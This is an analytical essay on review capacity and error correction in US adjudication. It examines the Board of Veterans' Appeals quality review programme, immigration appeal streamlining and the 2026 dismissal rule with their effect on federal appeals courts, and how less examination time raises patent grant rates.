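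The accuracy rate also did not seem to reflect changes in workload. The Board's output rose by 62%, from 52,661 decisions in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018, and the Board reported 94% accuracy for 2018. Extra staff may have absorbed some of the increase. But in 2017 about 100 staff attorneys had sent congressional committees a statement of lost confidence, blaming inaccurate decisions on the higher production quota, mismanagement and poor training. One judge said they could either have integrity or stay employed, and described signing decisions that would have been unacceptable in earlier years.

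In their companion law review article, Ames and colleagues argue that neither procedural rights nor internal management is enough alone, and that agencies need pressure from courts and outside groups as well as better management. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a due process case, the Supreme Court had tried to make agency decisions more accurate by giving people the kind of procedural rights they would have in court. Later scholars put more faith in internal management, including quality assurance. Ames and colleagues base their proposals on a pilot that Ames designed at the Board.

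### Is the court's standard the odd one out?

Board officials told GAO that the reviewing attorneys look only for "undebatable" errors because they must respect judges' discretion. This lenient standard also suits the Board, but that does not prove the Board chose it for that reason. The officials' explanation is fair when it comes to weighing evidence, because two careful judges can read the same medical opinions differently. Attorneys who objected whenever they would have decided otherwise would be acting as a second set of judges.

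It is a weaker defence of the gap that Ho and Marcus found, because that gap concerns explanations. An attorney can point out that a draft ignores an important medical report without telling the judge who should win.

The Board has a better argument against using the court's remands as a yardstick. In its comments on Curda's testimony, it points out that most remands come from joint motions rather than a judge's ruling, that the law may have changed since the Board decided, and that veterans leave more than 92% of its decisions unappealed. GAO replied that in a joint motion, VA generally acknowledges a factual or legal error or agrees that the case needs more information. But the court has also worried about careless joint motions. In a 2014 opinion, which a higher court later vacated, it warned against "remands merely for the sake of remands" by lawyers who had not yet read the file.

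Ridgway and Ames make the fullest case against the court's standard. Ames wrote that article while also working on the randomised study. The article and the study are consistent because the Board's attorneys could have been too lenient while the court objected to many decisions that had the right result.

Part of their evidence is that the court's judges disagree with each other. In fiscal 2016, one of the eight active judges affirmed the Board on 52% of issues and vacated or remanded 26%, while another affirmed 20% and vacated or remanded 60%. (An issue is a claim for one benefit, and a single case can contain several.) A draft that satisfied one judge might have failed with another, so it is hard for any reviewer at the Board to predict what the court will accept.

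The court also changes what the Board must do. In *Correia v. McDonald* (2016), it required more thorough examinations of damaged joints. That July, the Board's remand rate for affected claims rose from 54% to 62% in a month. Before the ruling, denials made without such examinations may have looked sound to everyone who read them.

The most useful evidence comes from earlier work that the article draws on, in which Ridgway followed 225 issues after the court remanded them in early 2011. The Board immediately sent 76% of them on to regional offices for more evidence. Veterans eventually won on 92 of the 225 issues (41%), but 60 of those awards rested on new evidence. The Board changed its mind on the evidence it already had for only 32 issues (14%).

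One reason for all the new evidence is that many veterans first get an attorney when they go to court, so a remand is that attorney's first chance to build the case.

The figures below give very different impressions of the Board's accuracy, partly because they describe different decisions.

| Who judged the decision | Which decisions | Share found defective |
|---|---|---|
| Board's review attorneys | Random sample of drafts | 5–9% |
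| Court | Drafts that the attorneys had passed and veterans then appealed | Nearly 75% |
| Board, deciding again on the same evidence | Issues that the court had remanded | 14% |

The court's figure has a strong selection effect. If veterans appeal eight decisions in 100 and the court sends back six of those, a 94% accuracy rate would be correct as long as the other 94 were all sound. Many probably were, because they include awards that veterans had no reason to contest. But some veterans with flawed denials will have given up, and nobody knows how many. The comparison between the attorneys and the court is more damaging to the Board, because selection can't explain why two groups reading the same decisions differed by a factor of six.

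Ridgway and Ames apply the 14% figure to the issues that the court's judges remanded in fiscal 2016, add the few that the judges reversed, and estimate that the court identified a wrongful denial in about 6.5% of the issues before it. Leaving out the issues that veterans had abandoned or the court had dismissed raises the estimate to about 9%. The 14% figure is based on only 225 issues, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 19%.

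It also depends on the Board judging its own earlier work. A judge who was wrong the first time may write a better explanation for the same wrong answer. But Ridgway and Ames note that some claims are close enough that a second review could reach either outcome.

They propose that the court ask whether the Board's findings of fact were clearly wrong, rather than whether the Board explained enough. They argue that the present approach mainly causes delay. Between fiscal 2009 and 2016, the share of issues that the Board denied fell from 45% to 24%, while the share it remanded rose from 37% to 54%. The share it granted, excluding decisions that only reopened a claim, stayed between 12% and 15% in every year from 2005 to 2016. The average time to process an appeal had more than tripled since 1991, to 1,698 days. The timing fits their explanation, although other aspects of veterans' claims also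 changed over those 25 years.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) lists the choice of standard among the questions that any quality assurance programme has to answer. The Board has also faced the opposite criticism, when GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) concluded that it was understating its accuracy.

Even if the court's remands are a poor measure of decision quality, reducing them was one of the quality review programme's official goals, so the programme failed by its own standard. And if the attorneys had turned many wrongful denials into awards, the appeal rate should have fallen, because those veterans would have had no reason to appeal.

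### Too few drafts and too few errors

The programme had two limits, and the first was the size of the sample. If reviewers read a random 5% of drafts, 95% of the errors would remain even if the reviewers found every error in the drafts they read and judges fixed them all.

The attorneys also found few of the errors in the decisions they reviewed. By the court's standard, they caught at most about one in six defective explanations. With 5% coverage, the review therefore caught less than 1% of all such defects.

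Even if the existing team had read every draft to its usual standard, it would have caught at most about 17% of the errors. The experiment compares the sampled cases with the rest, so it tests only detection and correction. It would have shown an effect if the attorneys had been good at removing errors from the drafts they read, however few they read.

Random review can also work indirectly. Judges who know that any draft may be checked might take more care with all of them, and lessons from the sample can feed into training. The experiment could not have detected this, because the benefits would have reached both groups equally. But Ridgway and Ames found that inadequate explanations made up a growing share of the court's reasons for remand after fiscal 2008, which gives no sign that the Board's explanations were improving. (A court that was becoming stricter would produce the same trend.)

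A small sample is much better suited to measuring accuracy than to correcting errors. According to the Board's documents, about 300 drafts a month are enough to estimate a yearly accuracy rate to within roughly 1.5 percentage points. That precision depends almost entirely on how many drafts the attorneys read. If the Board's output doubles, the same sample measures accuracy about as well as before but includes half as large a share of the errors.

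### The programme since the experiment

When Curda testified in November 2023, the Board was still reviewing drafts in much the same way. It sampled about 137 a month from its old appeals system and 164 from a newer one that took effect in 2019. An error counted only if a majority of the reviewing attorneys and their chief agreed that it met the Board's definition. In fiscal 2022 the reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts from the newer system, an accuracy rate of 91.9%.

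Judges were free to ignore the resulting memoranda. They asked for an error to be reconsidered only about once a month, but the Board did not track whether they corrected the other errors before the decision went out. One official calculated the accuracy rates, and nobody checked the work. The Board had also lost the original error counts for fiscal 2019 and 2020, so GAO could not verify the rates for those years.

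Over the three fiscal years to 2022, the court remanded about 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed. By comparison, federal courts remanded 65% of Social Security cases in fiscal 2025. The remanded veterans' cases returned to the Board and made up almost 14% of its workload in fiscal 2022. About three-quarters of the recorded reasons for remand concerned inadequate explanations. Board officials told GAO that they had not analysed the underlying causes and that reducing court remands was not their goal, although it had been one of the programme's two goals during the experiment.

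The reviewers also looked for some errors that never reach the court. In the newer system, 31% of the errors they found in fiscal 2020 to 2022 were improper remands, in which a Board judge sent a case back to VA for unnecessary work. Hennings (2026) notes in *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* that veterans cannot appeal these remands. Correcting one saves the veteran a pointless wait, but it can't reduce the court's remands and might add to them, since the Board may deny the claim instead. A repeat of the experiment today would also need to measure waiting times.

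The Board's output has continued to rise. It issued 103,245 decisions in fiscal 2023. By late July 2025, with two months of the fiscal year left, it had issued more than 92,000 for the year and was averaging nearly 2,550 a week, according to Audacy's *Board of Veterans Appeals surpasses 92,000 completed appeals ahead of 92nd birthday* (2025). Its backlog had fallen to 169,747 appeals, from about 208,000 in September 2023. At nearly 2,550 decisions a week, a sample of 300 drafts a month covers less than 3% of decisions.

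Hennings, a former Board judge who now works for a law firm that represents veterans, reports that the attorneys reviewed 3,598 decisions in fiscal 2024 and found 159 errors. Even if each error was in a different decision, that implies an accuracy rate of nearly 96%. Yet Hennings, citing GAO's figures, says the court returns about 80% of appealed decisions.

In fiscal 2025 the Board denied 20% of appeals in the newer system outright and remanded 39% in whole or in part. Hennings also reports that veterans take 8% to 9% of all Board decisions to court. If all those appeals came from outright denials, veterans would be appealing roughly four in ten denials. The real share is probably lower, because some veterans appeal after winning on one issue and losing on another.

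The Board has carried out two of GAO's four recommendations, according to GAO's updates to *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). In December 2024 it adopted written procedures for calculating the accuracy rate, now called a quality assurance rate, and a second official certifies the figures. Judges who receive an error memorandum now have ten days to say whether they will make the correction. Board officials say that most do. This closes an obvious gap but doesn't address errors that the attorneys never flag.

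The other two recommendations were still open in March 2025. The Board had hired a consultant to help it study why errors and court remands occur, but GAO was waiting for a written plan. The Board had also begun sending judges a monthly report on which of their decisions the court had remanded. It rejected the last recommendation, to study how consistent its judges are with one another, arguing that forcing consistency would threaten their independence. GAO replied that it had asked only for a study.

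In December 2025 the House of Representatives received a bill, the *Board of Veterans Appeals Annual Report Transparency Act of 2025*, that would require the Board to identify the causes of delays and remands in its annual report.

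## Immigration appeals: less review at one level, more load on the next

When Social Security's Appeals Council or the Board of Veterans' Appeals finds a flawed decision, it usually sends the case back down. Work can also move up, as it did after the US Board of Immigration Appeals began spending much less time on each appeal in 2002. Thousands of the people who lost there took their cases to the federal courts, and two of those courts received most of the extra work. Those two courts soon began overturning fewer decisions in ordinary lawsuits unrelated to immigration.

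### One member instead of three

The Board of Immigration Appeals is part of the Executive Office for Immigration Review, the Justice Department agency that runs the immigration courts. An immigration judge makes the first decision on whether the government may deport someone. Either side can appeal to the Board, but only the immigrant can appeal the Board's decision to a federal appeals court. Most immigrants have no lawyer. In 2024, 33% had one, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026).

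Federal statutes barely mention the Board, so the Attorney General can redesign it by regulation. The pressure to do so came from a growing caseload. The Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026) reports fewer than 3,000 new appeals and motions in 1984 and more than 28,000 in 1998. Three-member panels had normally decided these cases, but in 1999 the department allowed a single member to end some appeals by *affirmance without opinion*, an order that upholds the immigration judge's decision without giving reasons.

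In February 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases. A month later the Board's acting chair extended the streamlined process to all asylum and deportation appeals, as the law professor Bert Huang recounts in *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011). New regulations that August required affirmance without opinion in every case that met the criteria. The Justice Department also cut the Board's authorised membership from 23 to 11.

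To affirm without opinion, a member had to conclude that the immigration judge reached the correct result and that any errors were harmless. The issues also had to be either settled by precedent or too minor to need a written opinion. The immigration judge's decision then became the agency's final decision, even if the member thought its reasoning was poor.

A member in a hurry had a good reason to affirm, because only an affirmance could be this quick. A member who thought the immigration judge had reached the wrong result had to write at least a short order, and might also need two colleagues to help decide the case, since the regulations list a clearly mistaken finding of fact among the reasons for using a panel of three.

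The federal judiciary's newsletter, which Huang quotes, reported that the Board doubled its output almost immediately. If 11 members kept up twice the output of 23, the member time available per appeal fell by roughly three-quarters. Most of that drop would come from having one reader instead of three. If three members had read every appeal before the change, the time per reading fell by only about 28%. But some appeals had gone to a single member since 1999, so the time per reading probably fell by more than that.

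Huang reports that the Board upheld deportation in more decisions than before, and that over half of its decisions were summary orders with no explanation. Hurried members may have missed errors, but the backlog may also have contained many weak appeals.

Even after streamlining, appeals took about a year on average. In 2012 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the agency was reporting averages of 54 days for single-member appeals and 76 days for three-member appeals, while the averages from start to finish were 372 and 361 days. Since single-member appeals took slightly longer overall, most of the delay must have come from something other than reading the cases.

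### The surge in two circuits

The United States has 12 regional federal appeals courts, called circuits. An immigrant who loses at the Board can petition only the circuit where the immigration judge handled the case. About three-quarters of the people in the surge had cases that began in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, or the Ninth, which covers California and much of the West. *Response to an Unwarranted Accusation* (2017), by Jon Newman, a senior judge on the Second Circuit, gives the following counts of appeals from federal agencies, nearly all of which came from the Board.

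| Agency appeals | Second Circuit | Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Filed in 2001 | 237 | 1,054 |
| Filed in 2002 | 1,066 | 3,899 |
| Filed in 2005 | 2,784 | 6,870 |
| Pending, start of 2002 | 312 | 1,049 |
| Pending, end of 2004 | 4,924 | 6,509 |
| Pending, end of 2009 | 1,594 | 7,084 |
| Pending, mid-2016 | 732 | 4,890 |

Huang estimates that the surge raised each circuit's total caseload by more than 40%. Total filings in the Second Circuit grew by 66% between 2001 and 2005, and agency cases made up 87% of the increase. A staff attorney there described offices with narrow paths between tall piles of briefs.

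The Board's higher output was only part of the cause. A larger share of the people who lost also went to court, which Huang attributes to the growing number of decisions upholding deportation and to the lack of explanations.

Streamlining probably saved reading time overall. Moving an appeal from three Board members to one saves two readings, and a petition that reaches a panel of circuit judges adds three. By that count, the system still saves time unless at least two of every three streamlined appeals lead to a court case that would not otherwise have existed. But the Board saved the time while the courts, which must act on every appeal filed, did the extra work. None of the immigration officials involved seems to have realised that streamlining might flood the courts.

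### Huang's natural experiment

Federal judges had suspected for decades that crowded dockets were making them more reluctant to reverse. Judge John Gibbons noted that reversal rates had fallen while caseloads grew, and wondered whether appeals courts were keeping up partly by deferring more to trial judges. Judge Richard Posner suggested in 1996 that appeals courts might be correcting fewer errors. Ten years later he wrote that the courts had absorbed the growth "relatively painlessly" and that he had no impression that quality had fallen.

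Appeals filed rose from 40,893 in 1990 to 61,104 in 2008, and Congress added no appellate judgeships. But we can't tell from these long-run trends whether heavier caseloads lowered the reversal rate, because if the new appeals were weaker on average, the rate would have fallen even with plenty of judges.

The surge gave Huang a better test, using civil cases such as contract disputes, civil rights claims and copyright suits. The immigration cases themselves were unsuitable because the Board had changed its decisions at the same time as the courts became busier. Civil cases reach the circuits from the federal trial courts (district courts), which the Board's cases bypass, so the surge could not have crowded those courts. About the only way it could affect civil cases was by taking up the time of the appeals courts' judges and staff. Huang left out criminal and prisoner cases because Congress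 and the Supreme Court had recently changed the law in both areas.

The nine other circuits in the study received few of the extra cases. Suppose the reversal rate had fallen from 10% to 6% in a flooded circuit and from 10% to 9% elsewhere over the same years. The method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that the flooded circuit's rate would have fallen by one point anyway and attributes the other three points to the surge. In fact, the rate in the other circuits stayed roughly flat.

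Huang counted a case as a reversal if the appeals court reversed or remanded any part of it. Three years into the surge of immigration appeals in the Second and Ninth Circuits, each circuit's reversal rate in civil appeals was about four percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. The rates had averaged about 10% in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth from 1999 to 2001, so reversals fell by roughly a third.

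The estimate held up under several changes to the analysis. When Huang kept only cases in which every party had a lawyer, the fall was between 4.5 and 5.1 points. Removing cases that involved the federal government, whose lawyers may have been busy with immigration work, gave a fall of 3.6 to 6.7 points. Reversal rates in the two circuits had been rising before the surge, and Huang's main figure assumes that the rise would have levelled off. If it would have continued, the fall was a little over five points.

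The Second Circuit had also been short of judges a few years earlier. Five of its 13 seats were empty by the spring of 1998, and the chief judge declared an emergency. Reversals fell as the seats emptied and recovered once the Senate filled four of them later that year. Politics can't easily explain both changes, because the departures and the new appointments each raised the share of judges appointed by Democratic presidents.

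The main weakness is that only two courts received the surge. Anything else that affected both of them between 2002 and 2005, but not the other courts, would look like an effect of workload. With so few affected courts, the estimate is also less certain than its published margins of error imply. The episode with the empty seats makes a coincidence less likely, but only for the Second Circuit.

### Did the judges really have less time?

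Shay Lavie's *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure* (2016) studied the same surge and concluded that the Second and Ninth Circuits had adapted differently. In Lavie's analysis, the Second Circuit's reversal rate fell by only 1.3 percentage points, and the quality of the Ninth Circuit's decisions did not decline. The Second Circuit traditionally offered oral argument in nearly every case, and Lavie argued that an overloaded court that protects its procedures will let the quality of its decisions fall instead. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, the Ninth Circuit was more flexible, with slightly fewer dissents and slightly more published opinions.

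Huang and Lavie used different statistical methods to estimate what would have happened without the surge. That difference is apparently enough to shrink the Second Circuit's estimated fall by two-thirds and change the conclusion about the Ninth. Huang's results also depend on the assumed trend, though much less. The blog questions both articles and finds little evidence that procedures caused the differences Lavie described. In its yearly figures, the share of civil cases that the Second Circuit reversed jumped from under 3% to over 11% during 2005. The blog must count reversals more narrowly than Huang does, since Huang's average before the surge was about 10%. But a jump of that size in one year is a reason for caution about a change of one percentage point, or even four.

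Newman's article is a reply to Lavie by a judge who had served on the Second Circuit for decades and was defending its work. It is not a neutral account, but it contains evidence that neither Huang nor Lavie had. A rise in filings does not immediately increase judges' work. Newman counted the cases on the court's calendars by hand and found that panels considered 1,325 in the term that began in August 2000 and 1,531 in the term that began in August 2004. Cases per judge at each sitting rose by 17%.

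Most of the remaining cases were still pending. The Second Circuit's pending agency appeals grew by more than 4,600 between the start of 2002 and the end of 2004. The court did not start sending batches of immigration cases to panels without oral argument until September 30, 2005, at the end of Huang's study period.

This seriously weakens any account in which judges suddenly had 40% more cases to decide. It doesn't refute Huang, because staff still had to process the new filings and judges knew that the backlog was growing. But if the judges' own load rose by only 17%, a drop of more than a third in civil reversals would be a surprisingly strong reaction, so something else may have contributed.

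Newman also rejects the idea that busy judges affirm to save time. A reversal may need to address only one good argument, while an affirmance has to answer all the major ones. Newman cites four opinions reversing or vacating judgments in three to seven pages and four affirming in 20 to 35. These are hand-picked examples from one court, and the Sixth Circuit blog reports that reversals take longer in that circuit. Judges can also affirm in a short unpublished order, which would be much quicker than any of Newman's examples.

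Newman accepts the calculation of a 1.3-point fall but thinks a slight change in the mix of cases is the most likely cause. That is reasonable for such a small fall. It is less convincing for the four-point fall Huang found, because civil filings showed no abrupt shift and the other circuits did not follow the same pattern. Newman's best argument is that Lavie did not identify a single affirmance that should have been a reversal. Huang didn't either, and couldn't have, because the data record how each case ended but very little about what it involved.

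Huang's result did not reappear in the second database in Howell's replication, CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions. There, the number of civil reversals in the Second Circuit stays flat through both the shortage of judges and the surge. CourtListener has nearly all the opinions that set precedents but far fewer of the rest, and Howell concludes that it is too noisy to show the effect. The missing reversals may instead have been mostly in minor cases that the court decided without a published opinion, while the important cases got as much attention as before. The two databases alone can't show which explanation is right.

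Howell also studied a court whose load became lighter. In 1979 the Ninth Circuit set up a separate panel for bankruptcy appeals, which freed its judges for other work. Its reversal rate then rose by 1.5 percentage points relative to other circuits in an analysis of individual opinions, but in an analysis of yearly averages the rise was small enough to be due to chance. Huang would predict a rise, but this evidence comes from a single change at one court.

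An overloaded court can also take longer to decide appeals. The table above shows that the Second Circuit had cleared most of its immigration backlog by 2009, while the Ninth Circuit's was still larger than it had been in 2004. In the year to September 2016, the median appeal took 10.8 months in the Second Circuit and 15.2 in the Ninth. Newman uses these figures to question whether the Ninth Circuit handled the surge better. A study of reversal rates alone may therefore miss much of the effect of overload.

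### What a falling reversal rate can prove

If Huang is right that the surge caused the fall, it reduced reversals in the Second Circuit from about ten per 100 civil appeals to about six. That leaves the question of whether the four missing reversals would have been correct.

Nobody knows whether the reversals the busier court dropped were correct or false. If six of the original ten reversals had corrected real errors and four were false, dropping the four false ones would have made the court's decisions more accurate. But if it had dropped four of the six correct ones, it would have caught only a third as many errors as before. The published rate would be 6% either way. A court that demanded stronger evidence before reversing would probably lose some of both.

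The fall does show that a similar case had a different chance of success depending on how many unrelated cases were in the queue. If every appeal has a single right answer, then about four in 100 came out wrong either with the extra load or without it. The court's error rates under the two conditions must therefore add up to at least four percentage points. (Many appeals turn on standards that leave room for two acceptable answers, so even this minimum may be too high.)

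By the same reasoning, two circuits can state the same legal standard while the busier one reviews trial judges' decisions more leniently. Huang calls this a "silent split". The Supreme Court looks for circuits that openly disagree about the law, so it is unlikely to notice this kind of split.

Huang does not assume that fewer reversals are bad. An appeals court's advantage over a trial judge comes largely from having more time to study the question, so a court that loses that time may be right to trust the trial judge more. The hypothetical reviewers from the first section, who corrected 75% of wrong decisions and overturned 10% of right ones, did more good than harm as long as more than about 12% of the decisions they reviewed were wrong. If haste changed those figures to 60% and 15%, the threshold would rise to 20%. They should then leave more decisions alone, and ordering them to reverse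 as often as before could add errors.

But that is only an argument for using limited time well. The shortage still does harm, because the hurried reviewers in this example also catch a smaller share of the errors in the cases they review.

### Dismissal by default

The Board's own backlog came back, growing from 37,285 pending appeals at the end of fiscal 2015 to 202,946 at the end of fiscal 2025. The department expanded the Board to 28 members in 2024 and then cut it to 15 in 2025, arguing that more members had not produced more decisions. As evidence, the Executive Office for Immigration Review reports that 28 members completed 8,405 cases in the first quarter of fiscal 2025, while 10 to 13 permanent members and six temporary ones completed 11,473 in the last quarter.

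By those figures, the time available per case also fell. Working 40-hour weeks with no leave, 28 members could have spent about 104 minutes on each case, while the smaller group could have spent 44 to 52 minutes, close to the lower end of the range for Social Security's Appeals Council. These estimates leave out the time of any staff who help the members. The agency gives no evidence on whether the faster decisions were as accurate.

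In February 2026 the department issued a rule that would go much further. The Board would dismiss nearly every new appeal from an immigration judge unless, within ten days of filing, a majority of its permanent members voted to hear it. A single member could dismiss an appeal without passing it to the others. If the others received it but did not vote in time, it would count as dismissed. The Board would have to issue the dismissal order within 15 days of filing, and a federal court could then review the immigration judge's decision directly. The rule also cut the time for filing most appeals from 30 days to ten, with an exception for many asylum cases.

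In 2002, one member could uphold a decision but had to conclude that the result was correct. Under the 2026 rule, with all 15 seats filled, eight members would have to agree before the Board considered the merits.

The permanent members could not give every appeal much thought. The Board decided 55,065 case appeals between October 2023 and mid-September 2025, or about 540 a week. If new appeals arrive at that rate, a permanent member who spent ten minutes on each would need 90 hours a week. In practice, the first member to see an appeal would almost always have to settle it alone. The department states that the Board will consider the entire record before dismissing an appeal. But under the text of the rule, the single member must dismiss the appeal "without further consideration" unless that member refers it to the full Board.

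The government's main argument is that the Board almost never disagrees with immigration judges. It sustained 123 of those 55,065 appeals on the merits, or about one in 450. At 50 minutes per appeal, that is more than 370 hours of members' time for each appeal sustained. If those 123 were all the errors that review could correct, that much review time would be hard to justify.

But the figure leaves out remands, and the rule gives no count of them. Social Security's Appeals Council would also seem to find almost no problems if you ignored the 15% of cases it sends back. Some of the Board's remands don't involve errors, because it also sends cases back to update background checks or to let someone apply for a new form of relief. The share of appeals in which it found a real mistake must therefore be above 0.2%, but the published numbers don't show how far above.

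Using the low figure to justify even less review is also circular, because it assumes that Board members caught nearly every error. The figure comes from a Board that already decided most cases with one member and could affirm without giving reasons. If that kind of review misses errors, it will also produce few reversals.

The government has a stronger argument about delay. Shavell's theory, described in the first section, relies on people with no real case deciding that an appeal isn't worth the cost. But someone who faces deportation may gain from an appeal simply because it takes years. Even a hopeless appeal then has a high expected return, so a fee won't deter many people. The Executive Office for Immigration Review, which can waive the fee, reports no appreciable change in the number of appeals since Congress recently raised it to $900. Dismissal within 15 days would remove most of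 the benefit of delay and let people with good cases reach a federal court sooner, but the Board would lose most of its ability to tell good cases from hopeless ones.

### The objections and the courts

Five non-profit organisations that help immigrants sued, arguing that the rule violated the right to a lawyer and to meaningful review, and that the government had ignored alternatives. Fourteen former permanent or temporary members of the Board also opposed the rule, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR and DOJ issue final rule changing BIA administrative appellate review regulations*.

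Some objections concern what an immigrant can do in ten days. Under the older regulations, the notice of appeal was a preliminary filing, and the parties wrote their arguments after receiving a transcript of the hearing. Under the new rule, the notice would often be the only chance to raise an issue with the Board, and anything missing from it would count as waived. Someone without a lawyer could easily leave out their strongest argument. Since federal courts generally require people to use their administrative appeals first, a federal judge might refuse to consider that argument too. The rule would then reduce the number of errors that federal courts can correct, as well as the number that the Board corrects.

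Advocates also warned that the rule could shift pressure from the Board to the federal courts, according to JURIST's *Justice Department’s rule on immigration appeals draws due process concerns*. The department had already said that it does not expect a significant increase in court cases, because people who would have gone to court after losing at the Board will still go, and the courts could never review the cases that immigrants would have won at the Board.

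The second half of that reply is wrong for appeals that immigrants file. If the Board dismisses an appeal it would otherwise have granted, someone who would have had no reason to go to court can now petition a federal court. By the government's count, only about 60 appeals a year succeed outright, and some of those may have been filed by the government. But dismissal also gives people who would have received a remand a reason to go to court.

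Timing may matter more, because the rule applies only to new decisions and the department wants the Board to use the time it saves to work through the old appeals. At the pace of late fiscal 2025, that would take more than four years. Meanwhile, the courts would receive petitions both from people whose new appeals the Board had just dismissed and from people who had been waiting since before the rule. The department concedes that issuing more decisions a year could produce more petitions, but says that its interest in speed outweighs this. It does not estimate the number of petitions or consider how they might affect the courts' other cases, although the events of 2002 suggest that it should have.

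On March 8, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down part of the rule, one day before it was due to take effect. The judge held that the government could not cut review so fundamentally without first inviting public comment. Other parts survived, including a requirement that both sides file briefs at the same time. The court decided the case on procedure and did not rule on whether dismissal by default is lawful in itself. In June, Sury (2026) was still advising immigration lawyers in *New BIA Procedural Rules* that several provisions were not in effect.

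The government had meanwhile collected comments until April 8. On November 17, 2026, it published a final version that takes effect on December 17 and adopts the February rule "with minor changes", according to NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026). It keeps the ten-day filing deadline and still requires the Board to dismiss many appeals without considering their merits. EconoTimes' *US Cuts Deportation Appeal Deadline to 10 Days, Raising Fairness Concerns* (2026) reports an objection, in a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that this denies people a fair hearing. The comment period may answer the objection that decided the March case, but the plaintiffs' other arguments are still undecided.

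If the new rule sends a wave of cases to the federal courts, researchers could repeat Huang's comparison. They would learn much more if the courts also had other judges re-decide a random sample of civil appeals from before and during the wave, without knowing the original results.

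## Patent examination: what fewer hours per application do

Under the 2026 immigration rule, an appeal fails unless a majority of the Board's members act in time. US patent law has the opposite default. It presumes that an application meets the requirements for a patent, and an examiner who can't state a reason to refuse has to grant the patent.

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) make first decisions and don't hear appeals, but their work is a good test of what happens when checkers run short of time, because any flaw they miss goes into a granted patent. Examiners check every application, so coverage is 100% and the catch rate equals the detection rate.

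### How an examiner runs out of time

Patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, spread over as much as several years, according to *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, by the law professors Frakes and Wasserman (2014). In that time, the examiner reads the application and searches for *prior art* (earlier patents and publications that bear on the invention). They then write a letter accepting or rejecting the claims, answer the applicant's arguments and often interview the applicant's attorney.

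Some grounds for refusal need no search, such as a failure to describe the invention properly. To refuse an application for lack of novelty, the examiner must find a single earlier document that covers the invention. Obviousness usually takes longest, because the examiner has to piece together several documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. An examiner who finds no grounds for refusal has to grant the patent, even if the relevant documents exist and there wasn't enough time to find them.

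In 2010, a junior examiner told consultants working for the patent office about "essentially fighting for my life" instead of doing what seemed right.

A refused applicant can appeal or file again, but nobody appeals a grant, because the applicant is the only party to the case. Competitors can challenge the patent later, in federal court or before the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board, but they have little reason to spend the money unless the patent interferes with their business. As with disability awards, the ordinary appeals process therefore doesn't reveal wrongful grants, the errors that haste is most likely to cause.

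### The same examiner with less time

Examiners are federal employees on a numbered pay scale, and most of those in the study were between grades 7 and 14. Each promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets per application by about 10% to 15%, since the office expects better examiners to work faster. A grade 14 examiner gets roughly half the time a grade 7 examiner would get for the same application.

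Frakes and Wasserman used these cuts to estimate how having less time affects examiners' decisions. They matched 1.4 million applications filed since March 2001 and closed by July 2012 with personnel records for about 9,000 examiners. They then compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, whereas Huang could only compare whole courts. Supervisors assign applications roughly at random within a technical group, so a promotion shouldn't bring an examiner better applications.

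The table shows the hours for one of the simplest fields and one of the most complex. The last two columns give the rise in an examiner's grant rate since grade 7, in percentage points, before and after adjusting for years of service.

| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate | Rise, adjusted for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
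| 9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| 13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| 13, partial signing authority | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| 14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Frakes and Wasserman report that halving examination time raises the grant rate by 9 to 19 percentage points, or roughly 13% to 28%. Their later policy paper, *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017), gives 13% to 29%. These percentages are relative to the 68% grant rate in the study, so a 28% rise means 19 percentage points.

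Examiners also seemed to search less. Frakes and Wasserman couldn't observe searches directly, so they measured the share of prior-art citations in each granted patent that came from the examiner rather than the applicant. That share averaged 54.5% and fell by 4.0 percentage points between grades 7 and 14. Obviousness made up 45.4% of rejections on average, and its share fell by 4.4 points. Both changes are modest, and the citation measure covers only granted patents. But rejections for unsuitable subject matter or lack of usefulness, which need no search, did not fall.

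Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours per application as a grade 7 examiner, the overall grant rate would drop by about 14 points, or 60,000 to 80,000 patents a year. Assuming that examiners with grade 7 hours always decide correctly gives a rough estimate of the catch rate. They would turn away about 46% of applications, whereas examiners in the study turned away 32%, so the catch rate would be about 70%. Scaling the effect down to match the experience-adjusted column raises the catch rate to about 80%.

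The weak point in this argument is the assumption that examiners with enough time decide correctly. More time also lets an examiner build a case against a good application, and a lower grant rate doesn't show whether the refused applications were good or bad. Refusals aren't final. Repeat filings make up more than 40% of the patent office's backlog, according to the 2017 policy paper, so some applications that careful examiners refused would have been filed again.

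### Is it really the lost time?

Promotions usually come with experience, and experience could change how examiners decide. Lemley and Sampat had earlier found that more experienced examiners grant more patents, but they compared different examiners, and those who stay at the office for decades may always have been more generous. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions only with that examiner's own decisions at other times, which removes any fixed tendency to be generous or strict.

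Examiners also spend different lengths of time at each grade, which makes it possible to separate the effect of a promotion from that of another year of service. The grant rate jumps at each promotion from grade 12 upwards and eventually falls again. In grade 14, where examiners stay longest, the rate after nine years is about seven percentage points below its starting level. If experience alone made examiners generous, the rate should have kept rising. The decline also counts against the theory that the office promotes people just as they are becoming more lenient, and against the theory that higher pay raises the grant rate, since examiners keep getting raises within a grade.

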